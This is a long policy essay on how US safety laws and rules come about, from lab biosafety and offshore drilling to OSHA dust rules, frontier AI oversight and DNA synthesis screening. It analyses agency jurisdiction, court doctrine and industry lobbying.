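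Three incidents at federal laboratories came to light in 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, disclosed that its staff had sent live anthrax to colleagues who believed it was dead. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, but none fell ill. On 1 July a scientist found smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland, and two of them held live virus. That month the CDC's leaders also learned that one of the agency's laboratories had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to another federal laboratory. Staff at the CDC laboratory had known since May.

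Anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 were all on the federal list, so these accidents happened under the strictest rules the United States has for biological laboratories, which already required immediate reporting. People who want a biosafety statute often cite the incidents, but they are better evidence for independent inspection than for making guidelines binding. They are also a worrying sign of what may happen in laboratories with fewer resources than the CDC. The government responded through grants again, pausing new funding in October 2014 for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Congress passed no general biosafety statute.

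### Federal policy since May 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before a Biden administration policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect. The order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a stricter policy. It also called for new rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The new research policy came out in late July 2026, almost 11 months late.

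Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on a Chinese news site, gives the fullest account of the policy's terms. The policy bars federal money from seven kinds of experiment, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade the immune system, and reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 influenza virus. It also bars funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes that would be built from mirror images of natural molecules and might, in theory, threaten all other life. Earlier policies focused on listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic, while this one seems to cover every pathogen.

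Researchers and universities must identify risky work before they apply for a grant. An independent body, rather than the funding agency, then decides whether the work falls under the ban. This addresses an objection the biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised in the 1970s, when the guidelines were new, that NIH should not both fund and regulate the same research. Walters also saw good theoretical reasons to separate the two roles. Researchers who break the new rules can lose existing grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

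Scientists disagree about the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that it could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to frighten researchers away from studying infectious disease altogether.

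The critics can point to the projects that NIH and other agencies halted in 2025. About 40 remained on hold under the new policy, according to Huxiu, and about half of those dealt with tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to explain in detail how they would apply the policy. Those explanations are important because the policy is broad and a scientist cannot easily tell in advance whether an experiment would make a pathogen more dangerous.

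NIH developed its separate draft on biosafety, which would replace the 1976 guidelines, through a review that began in September 2025. It held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft. The draft would give institutions' own biosafety committees more responsibility and cut paperwork for low-risk experiments. Like the guidelines, it would be binding only as a condition of NIH funding.

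The White House says it also wants to manage the risks of privately funded research, and acknowledges that doing so would require Congress to pass a law. The best-known bill on risky research, which Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent board with power to block grants, but the bill would apply only to federally funded research.

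## Agency jurisdiction: when a regulator already has the power to act

An agency's jurisdiction, meaning its legal power over a subject, affects who writes a safety rule and whether Congress sees a need to pass a law. Officials who wanted to regulate private gene-splicing laboratories in 1977 had to ask Congress for a new statute, while OSHA already had the power to write a process safety rule for chemical plants.

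### Three starting points

If no agency has power over a hazard, only a new statute can impose duties on everyone. Supporters then have to get a bill through both chambers and signed by the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps, as they did with the gene-splicing bills.

An agency that already has the power to regulate a technology can write a rule without a new law from Congress. Legislators can then hold a hearing, write to the head of the agency and tell voters that the government is dealing with the problem, which is easier than passing a bill. Something like this happened after Three Mile Island and after the explosion in West, Texas.

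An agency that has the power to regulate a hazard but is not required to may leave it alone for decades. It may be short of staff, the industry may object, or the president's appointees may have other priorities. Outsiders can petition for a rule, but courts very rarely force an agency to start one that no statute requires. Petitioners have a much stronger case when the agency has missed a deadline set by statute.

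Oil tankers are an exception to these tendencies. The Coast Guard had power over tanker design from 1972 and considered protective double bottoms later that decade, but did not make them a general requirement. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress wrote a double hull requirement into statute. An agency that has considered and rejected a remedy can give Congress a reason to step in.

### Offshore drilling

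The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953 lets the Interior Department make safety rules for companies that drill on the federal seabed. From 1982, one Interior agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed, collected the government's royalties and inspected the rigs.

In 1991 MMS suggested that offshore companies run formal safety management programmes, with hazard analyses, controls on changes to equipment, and audits. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the oil industry and writes engineering standards, published a standard for such programmes called Recommended Practice 75. MMS left it voluntary. Companies did not fully embrace it, according to a later review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

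MMS reopened the question in May 2006, asking for views on options that ranged from voluntary to mandatory and from partial to comprehensive. It received only eight comments, according to *Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, the rule it proposed in June 2009. The proposal covered just four elements of the API standard.

The industry had helped to slow regulation. President Obama's national commission on the 2010 spill found that API had for years fought regulatory approaches such as mandatory safety management, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. API said the commission's report was unfair to the people who work in the industry. The commission also found that members of Congress and several administrations had failed to support better regulation, according to a trade summary by Oil & Gas IQ.

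On 20 April 2010 gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Interior Department was able to respond without a new statute. In May it ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked that order in June because the department had justified it poorly, and the department issued a new one in July. It also replaced the Minerals Management Service with a new agency, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, and later separated the safety inspectors from the officials who sell leases and collect royalties.

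Two rules followed in October. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) tightened requirements for cementing wells and for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. It took effect on 14 October, the day it was published, and the public could comment only afterwards. The next day the agency published its safety management rule, which adopted the API standard by reference and made it mandatory (BOEMRE, 2010).

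The safety management rule was only partly a response to the disaster. *SEMS Fact Sheet*, the regulator's own summary, says the agency had proposed the rule before the explosion. The rule took more than four years to go from first notice to final text, and the explosion came near the end of that period. The disaster probably prevented further delay and widened the rule from four elements to the whole standard. The drilling rule is a better example of speed, since the agency wrote it from scratch in under six months.

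Interior also had leverage that most regulators lack, because companies could not resume deepwater drilling until it let them. On 12 October, it lifted the halt only for operators that met the new requirements.

Congress, meanwhile, passed no safety statute. The House approved its reform bill on 30 July by 209 votes to 193. Senate leaders put off a vote on their own bill in early August, partly because senators disagreed about removing the $75 million limit on what a company could owe for damage from a spill. The Senate bill stalled two months before either of the new rules came out, so the rules themselves could not have caused the delay. Interior's announcement in May that it would tighten its requirements may have eased the pressure on Congress, but the dispute over liability and the sealing of the well in July seem at least as important.

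In April 2012, former members of the national commission gave the administration a B and Congress a D for their responses to the spill. That summer Congress passed a law about the spill, but the law mainly sent most of the penalty money to the Gulf states.

Relying on an old statute left the well control rules less stable. Interior issued stricter rules in 2016, loosened some of them in 2019 and restored some in 2023. Congress had set minimum requirements for process safety but not for well control.

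### Combustible dust

OSHA had ample warning about combustible dust. In 2003, three factory explosions involving plastic powder, resin and aluminium killed 14 workers. The Chemical Safety Board then searched for earlier cases and reported in November 2006 that 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005 had killed 119 workers and injured 718. It thought the true numbers were higher, and recommended that OSHA write a dust rule for general industry.

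OSHA had issued a similar rule for grain elevators and mills in 1987, and deaths from grain explosions fell afterwards. But in 2007 it responded to the board with a programme of extra inspections instead of a new rule.

On 7 February 2008 the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, exploded, killing 14 workers and injuring 36. The company had enclosed a conveyor belt, and sugar dust built up inside the enclosure until something, probably an overheated bearing, ignited it. The first blast shook loose dust that had settled on floors and beams throughout the buildings, and that dust also exploded. Regular cleaning would have prevented most of the damage.

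Representatives George Miller and John Barrow introduced a bill requiring OSHA to issue a temporary rule on combustible dust within 90 days and a permanent one within 18 months, much as the Clean Air Act Amendments had required it to issue a rule on process safety. The head of OSHA told Congress that existing standards already covered the hazard, and the White House threatened a veto. The House passed the bill on 30 April 2008 by 247 to 165, but the Senate never voted on it.

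Opponents reasonably objected that the 90 days left no time for public comment on a rule covering everything from bakeries to metal shops. Their claim that existing standards were enough was much weaker, because the Chemical Safety Board had examined that question two years earlier and disagreed.

President Obama's labour secretary announced in April 2009 that OSHA would write a dust rule after all. The agency published a list of questions that October and held public meetings. It had to consult a panel of small businesses before proposing a rule, but it postponed that step year after year. OSHA had still not proposed a rule in 2017, when, under President Trump, it took the project off its agenda, citing limited resources and other priorities.

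The change of president made it easy to drop the project, but the outgoing administration had supported the rule for most of those eight years. OSHA put much of its effort into a different rule, on silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer. It issued that rule in 2016, about 19 years after putting it on the agenda.

There is still no general federal rule on combustible dust. OSHA relies on the general duty clause, a workplace cleanliness standard, and an inspection programme it renewed in 2023. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, has since combined its separate dust codes into one, which is law only where a state or local government has adopted it.

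### Why OSHA takes so long

OSHA's statute requires more proof than Interior's because of a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a component of petrol that causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Oil companies sued, and the Court threw out the new limit. Under the lead opinion, OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk" that a rule would eliminate or reduce, and cannot simply assume that less of a carcinogen is better.

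According to the opinion, a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA has since used one extra death per thousand workers over a 45-year working life as a guide to what counts as significant.

The dust figures show what this means in practice. The board counted 119 deaths in 26 years, or about 4.6 a year. One death per thousand workers over 45 years is the same as one death a year for every 45,000 workers. At that rate, 4.6 deaths a year would reach the mark only if about 206,000 workers or fewer were exposed:

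4.6 × 45,000 ≈ 206,000.

A rule limited to the dustiest plants might pass easily, while one that covered every factory with some dust might not. This illustration is rough because the Court did not set a fixed line, OSHA does not apply the figure mechanically to explosions, and the board's count was incomplete. But it shows why the scope of a rule is hard to settle, and why OSHA needs good data on how many people work near a hazard to defend a rule.

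OSHA must also show that each affected industry can meet a standard and afford it. In 1989 it tried to save time by setting limits for 428 air contaminants in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately. Many of OSHA's chemical limits still date from around 1970.

In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant OSHA standards. They took more than seven years to issue on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The auditors blamed a growing number of procedural steps, shifting priorities and the demanding test that courts apply to OSHA's evidence.

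OSHA can skip the usual rulemaking steps by issuing an emergency standard, but only if workers face "grave danger". Courts blocked several of its early emergency standards, and after 1983 it issued no more until the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What the Supreme Court has changed since 2022

In November 2021 OSHA used its emergency power to require employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that staff were vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule would have covered about 84 million people. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it, six to three. The majority said that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, but that COVID-19 was a risk people faced everywhere.

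In June 2022 the US Supreme Court decided *West Virginia v. EPA*, on whether the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to push electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, and that a vague phrase in an old statute is not enough. This is known as the major questions doctrine.

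*Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, in June 2024, went further in that it applies to small questions as well as large ones. Courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute since 1984, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Days later, in *Corner Post*, the Court held that the six-year period for challenging a rule starts when the rule first harms the person suing, so a company founded this year can challenge a rule from the 1990s.

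Some old statutes remain secure after these decisions. *Loper Bright* accepts that Congress can expressly leave a matter to an agency's judgment, and the offshore drilling law does this fairly plainly. The risk is greater when officials apply a statute to something its drafters never had in mind, as British ministers did in 1978 when they used a workplace safety act to regulate gene splicing. An American agency that tried this today would face a serious risk of losing in court after years of work. More hazards are therefore likely to need a new statute, and frontier AI is probably one of them.

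### Who has power over frontier AI

Many federal agencies have power over particular uses of AI. The FDA regulates medical devices that contain it, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates self-driving cars. But no agency has clear power to set safety requirements for how a company trains, tests or releases a general-purpose model.

The closest thing to an AI regulator in the federal government is a small testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not enforce them. President Biden's administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute, President Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding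 Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The center depends on such agreements, since no law requires companies to hand over their models.

The center also has more ordinary weaknesses. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research. The report compares it with the highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and can then set national standards. The AI center also does testing, but it cannot set national standards.

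Congress could strengthen the center. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write it into statute and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. A statute would make the center harder to abolish. But more money might not give it the authority it needs, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

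Presidents have looked for that authority in older laws. In 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring AI companies to report on their models, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry in a national emergency. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. When his administration considered a mandatory review of AI models in the spring of 2026, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the possible statutes in *Kicking the Tires* and found no good one. The Defense Production Act lets a president give priority to defence contracts, subsidise critical materials and gather information about industry, and they concluded that forcing companies to submit models for vetting did not fit any of these powers.

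The president's order of June 2026 therefore made the testing voluntary. Companies may submit models for up to 30 days of classified tests, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the Treasury are jointly responsible for setting up. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order did not specify what happens if the testers still have objections after 30 days. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

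### The export order of June 2026

Days after that order, another part of the Commerce Department showed that the government could stop a model's release. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for all its customers to comply. The government was apparently concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards, which Anthropic said was a minor problem that other companies' models shared.

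The letter's legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text, which Bloomberg published. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to people of every foreign nationality. It also relied on treating access to a model as an export. Export rules cover releasing a technology to a foreigner on American soil, but someone who types a question into a model sees only the answer, not the underlying program. The bureau had also earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

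Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat handing over that version as a release. The administration had also made its position harder to defend in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden rule that would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

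A customer sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), so the order lasted 18 days and the main legal question remains open.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option except private, one-off orders like the directive. Such orders can be severe, but they are poor substitutes for a rule because other companies cannot learn from a secret letter what they must do, and nobody outside the government can comment on it beforehand. The Interior Department's 2010 halt to drilling was also abrupt and legally shaky, but it led within months to published rules that applied to every operator.

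The table sums up the powers of the main federal bodies.

| Body | What it can do about a frontier model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's testing center | Test models that companies submit | Cannot demand a model or delay its release |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a licence for exports | Unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export |
| CISA, National Security Agency, Treasury | Set up classified tests | Companies take part by choice |
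| Federal Trade Commission | Act against unfair or deceptive business conduct | No clear power to set technical safety standards |
| White House task force | Recommend policy to the president | Cannot make rules |

### The White House task force

President Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed the White House accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

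The group has 120 days, which would end in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes a divided group. The treasury secretary and the chief of staff have encouraged some oversight, while others in the administration fear that regulation would slow the companies down. Kupor said that fixed rules could soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. Fredrickson had made a similar case for NIH's guidelines, which then proved slow to change. A statute can also leave the details to an agency, as the process safety law did.

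Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law. They are partly right, because directors who ignore a written warning, or companies that mislead investors about one, can face lawsuits and penalties. But securities law protects investors, so it does very little for an injured bystander, and a company that tells its investors about a danger has largely met its duty to them.

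The White House has also drawn the testing center closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the center would start reporting to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Supporters hope this will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will shape its findings. Both could be right. Congress made the Chemical Safety Board independent because of concerns similar to the critics', and MMS showed the risk of having an industry's inspectors answer to people who want it to grow.

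### Which committee should write the law

Congressional committees also have jurisdictions, which affect what a bill contains. The House science committee oversees NIST, which is not a regulator. Alongside the testing center bill, the committee approved measures for guidelines on data, resources for documenting models and a programme for tracking AI flaws, all of them voluntary. A bill that imposed duties on companies would involve the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and most business regulation. If the bill also let people sue developers, the judiciary committee could claim jurisdiction. The intelligence, armed services and homeland security committees each have an interest in the models' security risks.

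The Speaker can send one bill to several committees, and each can delay it or demand changes. Similar disputes over jurisdiction delayed the drug bill of the 1930s and may have helped kill the gene-splicing bill of 1978.

By late November 2026, bipartisan work on AI bills was gaining momentum but running into turf battles between committees, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal's further claim that these turf fights, not disagreements over policy, are blocking a law seems too strong. The Times report also cited the slow pace of legislating, and members disagree about policy questions, including whether a federal law should override state ones.

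In September, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a way around the problem, a Senate select committee on AI that could subpoena executives and company records. But select committees mostly investigate, and many cannot send bills to the Senate floor. Without that power, the new committee could expose a problem but would have to leave the drafting of legislation to the committees already competing for it.

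Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. In 1946 Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers and the power to write bills on the subject. Eight years later Congress passed the law that let private companies run licensed reactors. Having a single committee in charge probably helped, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because the government owned nuclear technology and companies needed a law before they could enter the business, while AI companies need no such permission.

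The task force could make the committee problem worse. Kupor suggested that it might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. Each agency already answers to its own committees, and those committees would then have another reason to defend their share of AI regulation against a single AI law.

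## Industry structure: who pays, who gains, and when firms ask for a law

Much of the pressure on Congress and its agencies comes from the companies that a safety law would bind. Most industries resist such laws, and without a recent disaster they usually win. A few have asked for them, as aviation companies did in the 1920s and leading makers of synthetic DNA do now.

### Why small groups organise better than large ones

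In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why companies so often outmatch the people they put at risk. He disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it. A safer chemical plant benefits everyone who lives nearby, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each neighbour does best by leaving the work to the others, so in a large group very little gets done. Olson thought this held even when everyone in the group agreed on the goal and how to reach it.

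Suppose that passing or defeating a law is worth V to a whole group, that one member would receive a share F of that gain, and that the campaign costs C. That member would gain by paying for the entire campaign alone whenever

F × V > C.

As an invented example, suppose that defeating a rule would save an industry $100 million and the campaign would cost $5 million. A company with a fifth of the market would save $20 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. Now suppose the rule would spare ten million residents a total of $200 million in harm. Each resident would gain only $20, so none would spend $5 million to defend the rule, and the industry wins even though the residents together have twice as much at stake.

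Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even by paying the full cost of the shared benefit, and "latent" if it was so large that nobody would notice whether any one member contributed. Most industries are small enough to organise. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a latent group, so an industry has the most influence over rules that affect only that industry.

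Large groups can organise if they offer their members something that outsiders cannot get. In Olson's example, doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Similarly, the hospital unions that petitioned OSHA over hepatitis B already existed to bargain over pay.

Olson was too pessimistic about large groups. In laboratory experiments with up to 100 people, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) found that large groups could pay for a shared benefit as well as small ones did. A hundred people is far fewer than ten million residents, but real organisations have also done better than Olson's theory predicts. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to more than 550,000 about ten years later. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, attributes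 the survival of such groups largely to members who give small sums because they believe in the cause.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or are spread over many. Gustavsson (1980) describes this scheme in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. The table uses the now-standard names for the four combinations, as given in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups.

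| Who gains | Who pays | Name | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | A quiet favour, such as a subsidy or tariff |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | A bargain that both sides keep trying to reopen |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Nothing, until an event or an advocate rouses the public |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Little group conflict, as over social security |

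Most safety laws belong in the third row. A rule for chemical plants slightly reduces the risk to millions of people and imposes large costs on a few hundred companies. The companies read the proposal and hire lawyers, while most of the people it would protect never hear of it. Wilson thought that organised groups could seldom put a wholly new policy on the agenda by themselves, and that this usually took a dramatic event, exceptional leadership, a change in who held power, or ideas that built up through the news media.

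The "entrepreneur" in the name is an advocate who does the work the public will not do for itself. Melnick gives the example of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. Reporters passed the labels on, and challengers used them at elections. Nader never organised consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. After he had roused voters a few times, the threat of rousing them again was often enough to influence Congress.

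Wilson also expected these advocates to avoid compromise, because a bill that attacks a recognisable villain loses its appeal once its sponsors bargain with that villain. This fits Kahn's finding that bills that followed disasters were bolder than usual and lost moderate votes.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticises Wilson for treating costs and benefits as fixed before the politics began. Legislators can change both by exempting small companies, adding a subsidy or limiting what a company owes after an accident, and each change alters who has a reason to fight. The table therefore describes particular bills better than hazards. A combustible dust rule, for instance, would have imposed costs on many industries and offered none of them anything in return.

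### Why a company might want to be regulated

A safety rule usually raises prices across an industry, but it raises costs by different amounts for different companies. Melnick draws on the work of Robert Leone, who pointed out that a company comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own costs do:

change in profit per sale = rise in price − rise in the company's own cost.

Suppose a safety check costs $3 per order and only careful companies do it. A rule then requires every company to do it, and the market price rises by $2. Careful companies gain $2 per order because their costs have not changed, while careless companies lose $1 because their costs rise by $3. Careless companies also can no longer undercut careful ones by skipping the check.

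Public trust can matter more to firms than costs when customers cannot judge safety. An air passenger in 1925 could not tell a sound aeroplane from a dangerous one, so each crash hurt every airline. A binding rule enforced by inspectors is more convincing than a company's own assurances.

Companies also seek protection from lawsuits, which only a legislature can reliably give. Companies that operate in many states often prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, though smaller firms may prefer to risk whatever rules the states adopt.

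A company may support a law without expecting to profit from it. Some companies decide that a law is coming and back the version they dislike least. Melnick thinks industry is usually the junior partner in alliances with a law's other supporters, which he describes with the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers." Baptists want bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same because it is good for business. The bootleggers benefit, but they could not have passed the law without the Baptists.

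### Aviation, 1926

The American aviation industry had several reasons to want regulation in the early 1920s. Anyone could fly passengers in any aircraft, and the public was wary. Airlines could not get liability insurance, and there were few airports or navigation lights. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal aviation regulator, people with commercial interests in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government".

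Several bills failed anyway. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs blames "indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness". Aircraft makers distrusted each other and competed for a tiny market, so they could not agree on what to ask for. Many politicians were still angry about the industry's dismal wartime production, and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover. Hoover mishandled the drafting of one bill and alienated influential congressmen.

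The Kelly Act of 1925, which gave private companies contracts to carry airmail, brought large investors into an industry that still lacked safe routes and public confidence. In Olson's terms, the industry now had members with enough money at stake to pay for a campaign.

A disaster outside commercial flying also played a part. In September 1925 the navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. President Coolidge ordered Mitchell's court-martial and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation as a whole. The board called 99 witnesses, reported in little more than a month, and recommended a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department.

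The Senate passed a short bill in December 1925. The House rewrote it to cover flights within a single state and to give the government power to suspend certificates. Some members objected to the Commerce Secretary's new powers, the possible cost of airports, and the effect on landowners' rights to the air above their property. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) gave the aviation industry a lot in return for regulation. The government would license pilots and certify aircraft, but it would also build and run navigation aids and pay for research to improve them. Section 3 limited civil aircraft registration to aircraft owned by American citizens. The first regulations came out on 31 December 1926, and owners, pilots and mechanics who failed to apply in time faced a $500 fine. Because aviation companies could be regulated and still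 profit, this law was much easier to pass than the usual safety law.

### Nuclear power, 1954 and 1957

Nuclear companies accepted federal licences because they could not enter the business without them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission. By the early 1950s, utilities and equipment makers wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted American companies to compete with Soviet and British programmes.

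The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them and was satisfied that they would not endanger the public. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The United States had no civilian power reactors when the law passed, so there had been no accidents at them and opponents of safety licensing had no existing business to defend. The companies that wanted the law would have to obey it themselves. In Wilson's table this was mostly client politics, with safety requirements attached. The commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, a conflict that Congress did not end until 1974.

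A licence did not protect companies from lawsuits. Insurers agreed to pool about $60 million of cover for each reactor, then a very large sum. But in March 1957 a study for the commission estimated that the worst conceivable accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The study rated such an accident extremely unlikely, but that did little to reassure company directors. General Electric and Westinghouse, which made the reactors, were unwilling to continue without protection.

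Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. A reactor owner had to buy the insurance available, the government would pay up to $500 million more, and nobody would owe anything beyond the total of $560 million. That was 8% of the damage in the worst case:

560 ÷ 7,000 = 0.08.

In exchange, the public got an assured fund for victims, which a bankrupt utility could not have provided. The same Act gave the commission's expert safety committee a permanent legal basis and required it to publish its reports on power reactors. Clinton Anderson, the bill's Senate sponsor, had been angry that the commission approved a reactor near Detroit in 1956 despite the committee's doubts.

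Congress meant the cap to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years, although reactor owners now provide nearly all of the fund, which exceeds $16 billion. The case shows that an industry may cooperate only if its liability is limited, and that such a limit can be very hard to withdraw.

### Makers of synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Someone could use the same service to obtain part of a dangerous virus. After scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA in 2002, private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without proper vetting.

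Gene synthesis companies screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and by checking that customers are who they claim to be. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to set common standards, partly so that a customer refused by one company could not just try the next. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

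Screening nucleic acid orders costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without disclosing it, but the gap is wide enough to worry companies that pay for screening.

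The federal government first made screening a condition of funding. A 2024 framework required grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting with sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

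Under a U.S. policy that takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that print them from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must normally refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

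These penalties are serious, but a privately funded laboratory can still buy from anyone. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to. Suppliers that screen would therefore still face cheaper rivals in the private market, which helps explain why companies such as Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed legislation.

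On 29 January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call it the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. The House also has a bipartisan bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for a law, wants Congress to merge the two, cover every supplier regardless of its customers, and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules.

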